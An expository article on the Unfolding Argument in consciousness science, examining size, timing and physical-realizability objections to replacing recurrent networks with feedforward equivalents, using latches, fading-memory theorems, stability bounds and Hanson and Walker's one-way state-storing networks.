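# Size, Timing and Physical-Realizability Objections to Unfolding Recurrent Networks

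## Unfolding a recurrent network and the argument built on it

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) argues that experiments cannot support theories on which a system is conscious because of how its parts act on one another, and above all because its connections form loops. The argument rests on the fact that for any network with loops, one can design a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If two such networks respond alike in every experiment, no experiment can show that the loops matter for consciousness.

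Some critics reply that the loop-free counterpart does not copy the original network closely enough for the argument to work. They say it matches the original only for a limited time, must be larger to match it for longer, cannot learn while it runs, and cannot exactly reproduce a physical system that runs in continuous time. The strength of these objections depends on how the counterpart is built and on what the argument requires of it.

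### Networks with and without loops

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce its own signal. In a feedforward network, signals pass from layer to layer in one direction, and no path leads from a unit back to itself. In a recurrent network some paths do lead back, so the network's state depends on its earlier states. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020), a review of recurrence in vision, starts from a three-stage feedforward network and makes it recurrent by adding lateral connections, which return a stage's output to the same stage, and feedback connections, which carry it to an earlier one.

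When time advances in whole steps, one line describes a recurrent network:

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t))

Here h(t) is the list of all the units' activities at step t, and x(t) is the input at that step. U holds the weights of the connections from the input to the units, W holds the weights of the connections among the units, and f is the function that each unit applies to its sum. The output is some part of h. Any loops are in W. The network is feedforward if its units can be numbered so that every connection in W runs from a lower number to a higher one; otherwise it has a loop. In *Sequence Modeling*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville call equations of this type recurrent because they define the state at one time in terms of the state at the previous time.

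That dependence is also what makes it possible to remove the loops. The state h(3) depends on h(2), which depends on h(1), which depends on h(0). Putting each line into the next gives

h(3) = f(W f(W f(W h(0) + U x(0)) + U x(1)) + U x(2))

The only state left on the right-hand side is the starting state, h(0). The formula, read from the inside outwards, describes a feedforward network with three layers. Each layer is a complete copy of the recurrent network's units, with the same weights W and U, and receives the input for its own time step and the activity of the layer before it. Rewriting a recurrent network this way is called unrolling. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte distinguish unrolling in time, where the diagram shows one small network at successive moments, from unrolling in space, where each moment gets its own units and connections and the result is a different, larger network.

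In the debate over consciousness, "unfolding" means replacing a recurrent network, by any method, with a feedforward one that has the same input-output behaviour. Unrolling is one of several such methods, though in the textbook "unfolding" means only unrolling. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which the two systems must behave alike. They are input-output equivalent up to that horizon if they give the same outputs, exactly or within a stated error, for every possible sequence of inputs that fits within it.

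### A latch over three steps

A latch is about the smallest network in which a loop does any work. It has one unit, which switches on at the first 1 it receives and then stays on:

y(t) = x(t) OR y(t−1)

This is the general rule with a single unit, both weights equal to 1, and a function f that gives 1 when the sum is at least 1 and 0 otherwise (writing y(t) for h(t+1)). The unit's output goes back into the unit, and that wire is the whole of its memory. Over three steps the rule gives:

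y(1) = x(1) OR y(0)
y(2) = x(2) OR y(1)
y(3) = x(3) OR y(2)

In the latch, these lines describe one gate at three moments. The unrolled version has three gates. Gate 1 receives x(1) and y(0), gate 2 receives x(2) and the output of gate 1, and gate 3 receives x(3) and the output of gate 2. No wire leads backwards. Substituting as before gives the last output, y(3) = x(3) OR x(2) OR x(1) OR y(0). For the inputs 0, 1, 0 and a latch that starts off, both devices give 0, 1, 1. They agree in all sixteen cases (eight input sequences for each of two starting states) because each gate performs the same operation on the same values as the latch does at that step.

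In the latch, the starting state y(0) is the value on the loop when the clock starts. The chain of gates doesn't compute this value, so it must be supplied as a fourth input. If the latch is known to start in the off state, that input can be fixed at 0. But if the latch has already been running, y(0) depends on whether a 1 has ever arrived, and the chain needs that information. For the inputs 0, 0, 0, a latch that was already on gives 1, 1, 1, while a chain with y(0) set to 0 gives 0, 0, 0. In a larger network, the starting state is a list of activities, one for each unit. An unfolded counterpart that replaced a brain partway through its life would need that list.

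At the other end, the chain has no gate for x(4). A longer chain runs out of gates at a later step, because no fixed feedforward network can reproduce the latch's behavior indefinitely.

### Why some theories deny consciousness to feedforward systems

Doerig and colleagues direct their argument at what they call causal structure theories, and they discuss two. One is recurrent processing theory, which comes from the neuroscientist Victor Lamme. It holds that the first sweep of activity through the visual areas is unconscious, and that consciousness begins when signals return from higher areas and interact with the neurons the sweep activated. A feedforward system has only the first sweep. The theory's supporters cite recordings in which activity in the visual cortex rose after about 100 milliseconds when people or animals consciously saw a figure, but did not rise when another image masked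 the figure or under anaesthesia.

Integrated information theory reaches the same conclusion from a different starting point. Its proponents begin with features they find in every experience, one of which is that an experience is a unified whole, and they require the same of the physical system that has it. Cutting the system into parts must change how its states constrain one another, and integrated information, written φ, measures the size of that change. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) explains why φ is zero for any feedforward system. Outside inputs alone determine the state of the first layer, so that layer has no causes within the system, and the last layer has no effects within it. Neither can therefore belong to the unified whole. Once both are removed, the same is true of the new first and last layers, and so on until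 no layers remain. This holds however large the network is and however intelligent its behaviour. The two theories disagree about loops that carry no signals, because Lamme's theory requires that signals actually return, whereas integrated information theory requires only that they could.

### The four premises

Doerig and colleagues argue from four premises, which they label P1 to P4. In slightly different words:

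- P1: Science has to go by physical measurements, and in the study of consciousness these rest on what people report.
- P2: For every recurrent system there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and the other way round.
- P3: No experiment based on physical measurement can tell apart two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures brain activity or some other part of their inner workings.
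- P4: Researchers cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because the brain's role in consciousness is what they are trying to find out.

The argument concludes that causal structure theories face a dilemma over a person and a feedforward counterpart that gives all the same reports. If a defender of such a theory grants that the counterpart may be conscious, the theory is false, since it implies the opposite. If the defender insists that the counterpart is not conscious, the theory itself is the only ground for treating the two systems differently, because all the permitted evidence is the same for both, and the theory is no longer empirical science.

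Doerig and colleagues count electrodes in the brain and magnetic stimulation through the skull as inputs, so P2 also covers experiments that interfere with the brain directly. The counterpart doesn't have to be a whole brain. In one of their examples, a surgeon replaces the parts of the brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that receives and sends the same trains of nerve impulses as the parts it replaced. The rest of the brain carries on as before, and the patient still reports hearing the drizzle of the rain.

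The objections from size, timing and physical realizability attack only the half of P2 that goes from recurrent networks to feedforward ones. Whether reports and behaviour are the right evidence for consciousness is a separate dispute about P1, P3 and P4. For the other half of P2, Doerig and colleagues insert a recurrent device with as much φ as one likes into a feedforward network, then add a feedforward stage that undoes the device's effect on the signal. Limits on unfolding do not affect this construction, but it produces only systems with more φ than their behaviour calls for. To get a system that talks like a human being and has no φ, the argument needs the step from recurrent to feedforward.

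P2 is a strong claim about that step. It covers any recurrent system and requires the same input-output function, with no limit on the time horizon and no margin of error.

### Three constructions that could support P2

Unrolling supports the argument most directly. The unrolled network matches the recurrent network exactly up to the horizon, and the designer needs only the recurrent network's weights and starting state to build it. Unrolling also preserves the most of the original, since each intermediate state appears in one of the layers. It assumes that the original moves in discrete steps and that the designer has chosen a horizon.

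Doerig and colleagues lean mainly on a different result, universal approximation, for which they cite Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. The networks in this theorem have a single hidden layer, that is, one layer of units between input and output, and compute functions of the form

g(x) = β₁Ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + β_qΨ(w_q·x + b_q)

where x is a list of r numbers, q is the number of hidden units, the w's, b's and β's are adjustable, and Ψ is a squashing function, one that never decreases and climbs from 0 to 1. Hornik and colleagues proved two things about them. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error above zero, some network of this form stays within that error on every input in the set. For the much larger class of measurable functions, which takes in practically anything one would meet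 in an application, some network comes within the error except on a set of inputs whose probability is also below it.

The second guarantee alone is too weak for P2, because it lets the two systems differ greatly on rare inputs, which an experimenter might present. The first guarantee covers every input, and many recurrent networks qualify for it. If f is continuous, then h(3) in the formula above, like the state at any later step, is a continuous function of the starting state and the inputs. If the units jump between 0 and 1 and the inputs are continuous quantities, the output can jump too, and then only the second guarantee applies.

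In either version r is a fixed, finite number. A recurrent network has no such number, because it accepts input for as long as it runs, so one has to cut the run off at some horizon before applying the theorem. With m input values per step and a horizon of T steps, the last output is a function of mT numbers plus the starting state, and the theorem applies to that function. The earlier outputs need functions of their own, since an output due at step 2 cannot depend on the input at step 3. Universal approximation therefore still needs a horizon, as unrolling did, though it is easy to read Doerig and colleagues as if it didn't. It does allow more freedom in the design. For example, one unit that receives x(1), x(2), x(3) and y(0), and switches on when their sum is at least 1, gives the latch's third output without any chain of gates. Hornik and colleagues state that their results do not address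 how many units a given accuracy takes.

The crudest construction is a lookup table, which stores the right output for every possible input history and computes nothing. For the latch over three steps it has sixteen rows, one for each combination of three inputs and a starting state. Hornik and colleagues also proved that a network can implement such a table. Given any n distinct inputs and a desired output for each, a network with n hidden units can reproduce all n outputs exactly, provided that the squashing function actually reaches 0 and 1. The weights place the n inputs at different points along a line, and one more hidden unit switches on at each point in turn. Each unit's connection to the output adds the difference between one desired output and the next. The three-step latch would need sixteen hidden units under this construction, far more than it needs otherwise, and the number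 doubles with each further step.

P2 does not distinguish between the three. It requires only that some feedforward system with the right function exist, so a lookup table in network form would satisfy it as well as an unrolled brain. Doerig and colleagues accept that feedforward counterparts are often impractically large but reply that this does not affect the argument.

They also offer a practical illustration, which is weaker than the mathematics. A feedforward program learned to play Atari video games at a superhuman level, and two years later other researchers did the same with a recurrent one. This shows comparable skill but not input-output equivalence, because two programs can earn similar scores while making different moves on the same screen.

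### The same limits in the writings of the theory's defenders

Proponents of integrated information theory had described feedforward counterparts five years before the unfolding argument appeared. Oizumi and colleagues started with a small recurrent system that forms an integrated whole in each of its states, with a φ of 0.76 in the state they depict. They built a feedforward network with many more elements and connections, and with no φ, that gives the same outputs for at least four time steps. With nine possible inputs at each step, four steps allow 9⁴, or 6,561, input sequences.

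The feedforward network needs something to replace the memory that the loops provided, and Oizumi and colleagues used chains of nodes. If an output depends on an element's state x steps ago, they give that element a chain of x nodes. At every step, each node passes its value to the next, and no value moves backward. The last node then holds the value from x steps ago, which the network can combine with more recent values to compute the output. The length of the chain sets the length of the memory, because a value is lost after it reaches the last node.

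The second difficulty is timing. The feedforward counterpart has more layers than the original, so a signal passes through more stages. If each stage took as long as a step of the recurrent system, the correct outputs would arrive late, and an experimenter could measure the delay. Oizumi and colleagues therefore assume that one of the early transitions in the feedforward network is faster than in the recurrent one. This assumption is harmless in a diagram of logic gates, but it means that even this small example achieves equivalence partly by assuming faster components.

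They took the example to show that we cannot tell from a system's input-output behaviour whether it is conscious, and they called the feedforward network a zombie. Doerig and colleagues start from the same equivalence and conclude that the theory has a serious problem.

A year later, the theory's defenders Tononi and Koch (2015) included the time limit in their general statement of the equivalence. They write in *Consciousness* that one can map any neural network with feedback circuits onto a purely feedforward network that approximates its input-output relationships, "for computations bounded by a maximal time step". They cite Hornik and colleagues for this and note that the feedforward network will generally have many more nodes and connections. They repeat the restriction for the human brain, saying that a feedforward system that replicated the brain's behaviour within the time limit would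 pass for human in conversation and have zero φ.

The 2023 version of the theory replaces the time limit with a different restriction. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) states that a feedforward architecture can implement the behaviour of any "(discrete)" recurrent system. The word "discrete" excludes systems whose states change continuously, such as the brain on most descriptions. Instead of appealing to universal approximation, the paper cites a theorem that Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 about breaking finite-state machines down into simpler machines.

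Doerig and colleagues call the equivalence uncontroversial and cite the 2014 paper as proof that the other side accepts it. The other side accepts it with qualifications, for a stated number of steps in one paper, up to a maximal time step in the next, and for discrete systems in the most recent. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, who have no stake in the dispute over integrated information, also limit their version to recurrent networks that run for a finite time. P2 has none of these qualifications. To use the dilemma against a theory about human brains, a defender of the argument has to show that the qualified claim is enough or find a construction that doesn't need the qualifications.

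## Equivalence for a limited time and for unlimited time

P2, the premise that every recurrent system has feedforward systems with the same input-output function, can be read in two ways. The weaker reading, the limited claim, is that for every horizon there is a feedforward network that matches the recurrent network up to that horizon. The stronger reading, the unlimited claim, is that a single feedforward network matches the recurrent network at every horizon. The limited claim does not imply the unlimited one, because it allows a different feedforward network for each horizon. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

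Under the limited claim, the designer knows the time horizon before building the network. Unrolling proves this claim for networks that run in discrete steps, and universal approximation proves it within a margin of error for many of them. But P2 includes no horizon, so taken literally it is the unlimited claim, which the latch alone refutes.

### The latch against any feedforward network

For a comparison over unlimited time, the feedforward network has to keep running and accept a new input at every step. A row of k delay nodes, like the chains that Oizumi and colleagues used, makes this possible by holding the last k inputs and dropping older ones. Further layers, also without loops, can compute any function of these k values, so the output depends only on the last k inputs.

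No network of this kind can match the latch forever. If the latch starts in the off state and both devices receive a 1 followed by k zeros, the latch ends up on. If they receive k + 1 zeros instead, it stays off. In both cases the row ends up holding k zeros, so the feedforward network gives the same output, which must be wrong in one of them. This holds for every k, so a longer row only postpones the failure. Allowing a margin of error below ½ doesn't help either, because the right answers are 0 and 1 and any single output is at least ½ away from one of them.

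How often the network errs depends on its inputs. The network that gives 1 whenever there is a 1 anywhere in its row errs only when the last k inputs are all 0 and some earlier input was 1. If the inputs are coin flips and k is 20, the probability of an error at any given step is below one in a million. But an experimenter who presents one brief signal and then waits will see the error every time.

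Other recurrent networks are much harder to approximate. For example, a network that computes running parity outputs 1 when the number of 1s so far is odd. Whatever the last k inputs were, half of the possible earlier sequences make the total odd and half make it even. If the inputs are fair coin flips, every feedforward network with a row of k nodes is therefore wrong half the time once the run is longer than k steps.

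### Finite memory

The general result behind these examples predates the debate about consciousness. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) studied nets of idealised neurons that either fire or stay silent at each step. They proved that in a net without loops, the firing of any neuron can be described as a logical combination of statements that certain input neurons fired a certain number of steps ago. In a net with loops, they wrote, "reference to time past becomes indefinite".

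Kleene's memorandum *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951, published 1956) reworked this part of McCulloch and Pitts's theory. He called an event definite if its occurrence depends only on the inputs in a fixed number of the most recent steps. With one input neuron and three steps, there are eight possible input histories. Each definite event corresponds to a choice of which histories make it occur, so there are 2⁸, or 256, definite events. Kleene showed that loop-free nets can represent all definite events and no others.

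A net for a given definite event can be built with one neuron for each input history that counts as the event's occurrence, and a last neuron that fires if any of those neurons did. The last neuron gives the answer two steps late. (Kleene's neurons cannot fire unprompted, so if the event can occur when no input neuron has fired, the net has to signal it by a neuron's silence.) For the converse, the firing of any neuron in a loop-free net depends on the neurons that connect to it, one step earlier, and their firing depends on the neurons that connect to them. Since there are finitely many neurons and no loops, every path traced backward ends at an input neuron, and the longest path sets how many past steps can affect the firing.

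Kleene also drew the latch as a neuron that excites itself. If the past is infinite, the neuron's firing does not show that an input ever arrived, because the neuron may have been firing forever. He proved that with an infinite past, no finite machine, with or without loops, can represent anything except definite events. The loop thus adds something only if there is a first moment with a known starting state. Kleene therefore gave his nets a first moment, and remarked that any living organism or actual robot has only a finite past.

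*The Theory of Definite Automata* (Perles, Rabin and Shamir, 1963) applied the idea to machines in general. Roughly, a definite automaton is one whose action depends only on its last k inputs for some fixed k, which is what finite memory means here. *On Definite Automata and Related Systems* (Steinby, 1969) states that an automaton is definite if and only if a loop-free network can realize it. "Loop-free" here also rules out parts that store a state of their own, so the result does not cover one-way machines built from such parts.

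Steinby derives from the work of Perles and colleagues that if a machine with n states has finite memory, its last n − 1 inputs are enough to determine its state. The latch has two states, so with finite memory its last input alone would determine its state. But after a 0 the latch may be on or off, so it doesn't have finite memory. Neither does the running parity, because after either input the total may be odd or even.

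Recurrent networks have no such restriction. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) notes that they can implement any finite-state machine. The claim of exact equivalence for unlimited time therefore fails for every recurrent network that retains even one piece of information about its input for as long as it runs.

### Fading memory

The unlimited claim does better when old inputs gradually lose their effect. Replace the latch with a leaky unit, whose state is half its previous state plus the new input:

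h(t) = ½ h(t−1) + x(t)

An input that arrived j steps ago contributes (½)ʲ of its original size. If inputs never exceed 1 in size, then everything older than the last k inputs contributes at most 2 × (½)ᵏ in total, which is less than 0.01 for k = 8. A feedforward network with a row of eight delay nodes therefore stays within 0.01 of the leaky unit for as long as the two run. Its errors don't build up, because it computes each output from only the eight inputs in the row. The match is never exact, because old inputs always leave some trace in the leaky unit.

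Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, proved the general theorem. A system has fading memory if two input histories that have been nearly the same for long enough give nearly the same output now, however much they differed before that. Earlier approximation results held over finite stretches of time, while theirs hold for all time. For systems that move in discrete steps, Boyd and Chua showed that a nonlinear moving-average operator, which computes a fixed function of a limited number of recent inputs, can approximate any time-invariant system with fading memory. (A time-invariant system is one that follows the same rule at every moment.)

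This is the row of delay nodes again, and an ordinary feedforward network can compute the function. *The identification of nonlinear discrete-time fading-memory systems using neural network models* reduces the problem to approximating continuous functions on closed and bounded sets, and Hornik and colleagues showed that feedforward networks can do this. So for each margin of error, one feedforward network stays within it at every horizon.

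How long the row must be depends on how fast the memory fades. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a recurrent network stable if, for some number λ below 1, each step shrinks the distance between any two states to at most λ times what it was, provided both receive the same input. Suppose that inputs never exceed B in size, and that a change in the input moves the next state by at most L times as much. A window of k steps then keeps the state within ε of the original if

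k ≥ log(LB / ((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ)

The proof compares the recurrent network with a copy that starts from zero k steps ago and then receives the same inputs. In a stable network of the usual kind, where zero input leaves a zero state at zero, the state never exceeds LB/(1 − λ) in size. Since the copy starts at zero, the two states initially differ by at most this amount. Each step multiplies the gap by at most λ, so after k steps it is at most λᵏLB/(1 − λ). Requiring this to be at most ε gives the formula. Miller and Hardt then unroll the copy into a feedforward network of depth k, which slides along the input one step at a time.

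With L and B equal to 1 and an allowed error of 0.01, the formula gives 8 steps for λ = 0.5, 66 for 0.9, 917 for 0.99 and 11,508 for 0.999. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes comparatively few extra steps, about 22 at λ = 0.9. No λ below 1 applies to the latch, because an input of 0 leaves its on and off states as far apart as before.

Small weights guarantee stability. If a network's units apply the tanh function, which flattens out at −1 and 1, it is enough that the weight matrix W shortens every list of activities it multiplies. But such a network can't be a latch, so the networks that are easiest to match for unlimited time can't store information indefinitely. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* makes the same point about reservoir networks, which are recurrent networks whose recurrent weights aren't trained: if they are contractive, which is the same condition, there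 are finite-state machines they can't implement.

Miller and Hardt also tested how much trained networks lose when forced to be stable. They trained simple recurrent networks and LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control how long a value stays) on four tasks, then retrained them under the constraint. The simple networks did about as well on all four. The LSTMs did as well on predicting notes in Bach chorales and nearly as well on labelling words in travel queries, but they got worse at predicting text. On word prediction, their perplexity, a measure of error, rose from 95.7 to 113.2. Miller and Hardt argue that this gap overstates the need for lasting memory, because the unconstrained networks often behaved as stable ones on the actual data. Still, the results support the exception for many tasks but leave it in some doubt for language. Approximation can also fail for reasons unrelated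 to storage. *Feed-forward approximations to dynamic recurrent network architectures* (2017) warns that its feedforward approximations are inaccurate where the recurrent network oscillates or is unstable.

With fading memory, the feedforward network no longer depends on the time horizon, but it still depends on the margin of error, since a smaller margin requires a different network. Hutter, Abadie and Bölcskei (2025), in *A Quantifier-Reversal Approximation Paradigm for Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that recurrent networks can avoid this second dependence too. For any polynomial in one variable, they construct a single recurrent network, with fixed connections and weights, whose error falls exponentially the longer it runs and so eventually drops below any given margin.

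No single feedforward network built from ReLU units (which pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into 0) can approximate even x² with arbitrarily small error. Its graph consists of finitely many straight pieces, so it differs from the curve by at least some fixed amount somewhere. Unrolling the recurrent network for any number of steps gives a feedforward network with the accuracy reached by then, but each further gain in accuracy requires another, larger feedforward network.

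### Whether memory fades in the brain

None of these theorems gives a value of λ for the brain, and Miller and Hardt's measurements come from trained networks. But a person's behaviour looks more like the latch's than the leaky unit's, because someone who hears a name in the morning can repeat it in the evening, after thousands of other inputs.

But the name may not be stored in activity going round in loops. McCulloch and Pitts distinguished such activity from learning, which they described as a lasting change that can survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma. A memory that survives a coma probably doesn't depend on uninterrupted activity. Long-term recall is therefore compatible with fading memory in the brain's activity. This is only a limited defence of P2, which concerns the input-output function of the whole brain, including lasting changes. Whether a feedforward network can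 match a brain that learns is a question about plasticity.

Noise also makes activity fade, even in a latch. Suppose that at each step the latch has a one in 500 chance of losing its state and taking a random one. After k steps without a 1, the chance that it has never lost its state is 0.998ᵏ. This falls below one in a hundred after about 2,300 steps, and from then on the starting state hardly matters. A feedforward network with its own random units and a window of that length could imitate the noisy latch for unlimited time, with at most a one in a hundred chance of error at any given step. Neurons are noisy, so something similar may hold for the activity of a brain. The window could still be long, because Kleene pointed out that duplicating nets makes fallible neurons reliable, and a well-protected memory could last longer than a lifetime.

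### Static functions and temporal patterns

In *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, the psychologist Marius Usher (2021) argues that the universal approximation theorem does not support a robust equivalence between the two kinds of network. In his view, the equivalence may hold only for static functions from an input layer to an output layer, and may fail for temporal patterns and for how a network reacts to structural perturbations (changes in its wiring).

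Usher is right that the functions Hornik and colleagues approximate in their theorem don't involve time. But up to a horizon, the inputs from successive steps can be treated as one list of numbers, and the unrolled network produces the outputs in order, as the three-gate chain does for the latch. Unrolling therefore answers the objection about temporal patterns up to that horizon. The objection still holds for longer times unless the memory is finite or, if a match within some margin of error is enough, fading.

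The point about structural perturbations is harder to dismiss. Suppose an experimenter cuts the latch's loop after the first step and the inputs are 1, 1, 0. Without its loop the latch repeats its input, so it gives 1, 1, 0. If the experimenter instead cuts the wire between the first and second gates of the chain, the second gate still feeds the third, and the chain gives 1, 1, 1. To imitate the damaged latch, the experimenter has to cut every later wire as well. A designer could allow for this by treating the cut as one more input and delivering it to all the later gates, much as Doerig and colleagues treat magnetic stimulation of the brain, but this works only for kinds of damage the designer anticipated.

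### The exact conditions of a recent proof

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact version of the limited-time claim for networks with noise. These networks have n binary units that update simultaneously, and each unit's probability of being on depends on the network's previous state. For every such network and any chosen horizon T, there is a feedforward network with n(T + 1) units, φ = 0 and the same input-output behaviour at that horizon.

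The construction applies unrolling to a probabilistic network. The units of layer 0 have no incoming connections and are on or off with equal probability, except at time 0, when the experimenter sets them to the desired starting state. Every unit in a later layer follows the same probabilistic rule as the corresponding unit of the recurrent network, but takes its inputs from the previous layer. Layer 1 at time 1 then has the same probabilities as the recurrent network at time 1, and so on up to layer T at time T. As in any feedforward system, φ is zero because nothing in the network acts on the first layer.

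The theorem shows equivalence at any chosen horizon, which is narrower than equivalence up to that horizon. The input is a state set once, at time 0, and the output is the state of the last layer at time T. At time T + 1, the last layer responds to what the coins in layer 0 showed at time 1, which is unrelated to the state the experimenter set. The proof can be extended to show that reading layer 1 at time 1, layer 2 at time 2 and so on gives the same sequence of states, with the same probabilities, as in the recurrent network. But in an ordinary experiment, the output is read at one fixed place and inputs keep arriving, and the theorem as stated covers neither condition.

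He and colleagues also give a pair of four-unit systems that shows the strength and limits of the result. In the recurrent network, which has a φ of 0.28 bits, each unit takes input from the other three and turns on when an odd number of them are on, with a reliability between 0.78 and 0.85. The other system is a chain with a φ of 0. Its first unit is on or off at random with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it with a reliability of about 0.697. In both systems, the input is the state of unit 1. The output is the state, two steps later, of unit 1 in the recurrent network or unit 3 in the chain.

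In the chain, the input reaches the output through two imperfect copies. In the recurrent network, it reaches the output along three paths, through units 2, 3 and 4. The starting state of each of those units reaches the output along exactly two paths, and the two contributions cancel because only whether the total is odd or even matters. The output therefore depends only on the input and the units' noise. He and colleagues chose the chain's reliability so that noise affects its output equally often. From each of the 16 possible starting states, the output equals the input with a probability of about 0.578 in both systems, so no number of such trials can distinguish them.

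At other delays, the recurrent network and the chain give different outputs. He and colleagues compared them after one step and after three, reading the chain one unit further along for each extra step. The largest difference in the probability of an output was 0.477 after one step and 0.074 after three. They say that all the equivalences they constructed hold only for a particular delay or recording. This small pair relies on unrolling to show that φ can differ while one behavioural measurement stays the same, which is much less than P2 requires.

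### Every experiment ends

The main reply to the objection is that the unfolding argument does not need equivalence for unlimited time. P3 is about experiments, and every experiment has a last measurement. *When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) rejects the argument on other grounds, but it also describes the equivalence the argument uses as equivalence of behaviour in a consciousness experiment. For any such experiment, the limited-time claim implies that some feedforward network would have produced the same data.

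A single unfolded network can match a person's brain in every experiment that anybody could perform on that person, provided the designer sets the network's horizon beyond the person's lifetime. If the designer commits to a network with a shorter horizon, the experimenter can reveal the difference by running a longer test, in which a 1 is followed by enough zeros. Kleene's remark that an organism has only a finite past applies to its whole life as well, so a finite horizon is enough. The network may have to be absurdly large, but it is still finite.

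Running the experiment for longer also does not settle whether a system has loops. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to give the running parity of six-step sequences, and all 30 reached perfect accuracy. A feedforward network with a six-step window could do the same. It would fail if a seventh step were added, but a feedforward network with a seven-step window would not. In general, good recall after an hour rules out only those feedforward systems whose window is shorter than an hour. Behavioural experiments can put a lower bound on the window, but no finite series of them can show that a system's memory is not limited to a finite window.

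A critic may still object that the two systems would behave differently if they ran past the horizon. That is true, and if P2 is about all potential behaviour, however remote, it is false as written. It is less clear why a theory of human consciousness should be able to use that difference as evidence, since human lives also end. For a being with a limited lifespan whose brain moves in discrete steps, P2 needs to be reworded to include the time limit, but the dilemma remains.

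Defenders of the argument can also avoid the time limit. Usher and colleagues describe a later version that replaces the feedforward network with a robot controlled by a computer simulation of the brain. The computer stores the current state and updates it at each step, so a fixed number of layers doesn't limit how long it can run. But the simulation isn't a feedforward network, so the proof that φ is zero in such networks doesn't apply to it.

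## One-way networks whose parts keep their own memory

A feedforward network has no memory of past inputs because none of its units keeps a value after the signal has moved on. If each unit stored a value, but signals between units still travelled in only one direction, the network could run forever without growing. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, design networks of this kind. Each has exactly as many units as the recurrent network it replaces and goes through a matching sequence of states. They argue that its φ is zero. If they are right, the objections from limited time and from growing size both fail.

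### Two codings of a four-state counter

Take a counter that goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3 and then returns to 0, moving one step at each tick of a clock. Two bits are enough to store the count. In a looped design, the bits a and b follow the rules

a' = b
b' = NOT a

where the prime marks the value after the tick. Each bit needs the other, so there is a loop between them. A one-way design counts in ordinary binary:

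low' = NOT low
high' = high XOR low

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so the high bit flips whenever the low bit is 1. The low bit flips at every tick, regardless of the high bit's value.

| Count | Looped counter (a, b) | One-way counter (high, low) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A lamp that lights when both bits are 0 will light at every fourth tick with either counter, for as long as the clock runs. The two counters differ only in how they label the states. In the one-way counter, high equals the looped counter's a, and low equals a XOR b.

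The design can also take inputs. It counts coins instead of ticks if x is 1 when a coin arrives and the updates are low' = low XOR x and high' = high XOR (low AND x). The low bit is then the running parity of the coins, which no network without stored states can track beyond its window, so the one-way counter is not subject to the time limit.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) applies the idea to a tollbooth that raises its barrier after eight quarters. Both versions of the circuit use three flip-flops, electronic parts that each store one bit. For one version, Hanson and Walker labeled the eight states at random, except for the state that raises the barrier. The resulting circuit has loops, and its φ is above zero in every state. In the other version, the first bit flips with every coin, the second flips when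 the first is 1, and the third flips when the first two are both 1. They report that this version's φ is zero in every state.

Hanson and Walker's two tollbooths are the same size and equally economical. This matters to their argument because Oizumi and colleagues list economy of units and wiring among the benefits of integrated systems. If the tollbooths differed in size, a defender of the theory might say that a high φ goes with an efficient design. Hanson and Walker conclude that a theory of consciousness that relies on behaviour for its evidence should treat the two alike.

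### When relabelling is enough

Hanson and Walker find a one-way coding by sorting the states into groups that move together. In the four-state counter, each tick takes both even counts to odd ones and both odd counts to even ones. If one bit records only whether the count is even or odd, its next value therefore depends only on its current value. A second bit records which of the two even counts, or which of the two odd counts, the counter is at.

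The bit a in the looped counter divides the numbers differently, grouping 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. A tick from 0 to 1 stays in the same group, but a tick from 1 to 2 moves to the other group. So a can't update itself without information from b.

A machine with eight states and three bits needs three such divisions, each cutting every earlier group in half. Many machines don't have them. Suppose a four-state machine has three states that follow each other in a circle and a fourth that never changes. Any division into two pairs puts the fixed state with one of the moving ones, and after one tick the two are in different pairs. So no one-way network with two bits can run this machine. Hanson and Walker accept that some eight-state machines need feedback to fit into three bits, and say they know of no way to tell in advance whether a given machine does.

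### The Krohn-Rhodes decomposition

Machines that can't be put in one-way form by relabelling their states can still take that form if they get more memory. This follows from the theorem that Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965. The first part of such a construction works by elimination. Suppose a machine has n states. Stage 1 stores one state that the machine is not in. If an input never sends two states to the same state, stage 1 replaces its excluded state with the one the input sends it to. If the input does merge two states, the machine can't have reached at least one state at that step, and stage 1 excludes that one instead. Stage 2 excludes another state from the n − 1 that remain, and so on. After n − 1 stages, only the machine's actual state is left. Each stage needs only the input, its own memory and the memories of earlier stages.

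A machine in this form needs more memory. Stage 1 has n possible values, stage 2 has n − 1, and the last stage has 2. A machine with eight states goes from three bits to 17, and one with 1,024 states goes from 10 bits to 9,217. The increase is roughly exponential in the original number of bits, but unlike the size of an unrolled network, it doesn't depend on how long the machine runs. These figures are for the elimination method, which works on any machine. Particular machines can have much smaller decompositions, as the four-state counter does. Hanson and Walker say that Krohn-Rhodes decompositions are typically much larger than the smallest version with feedback.

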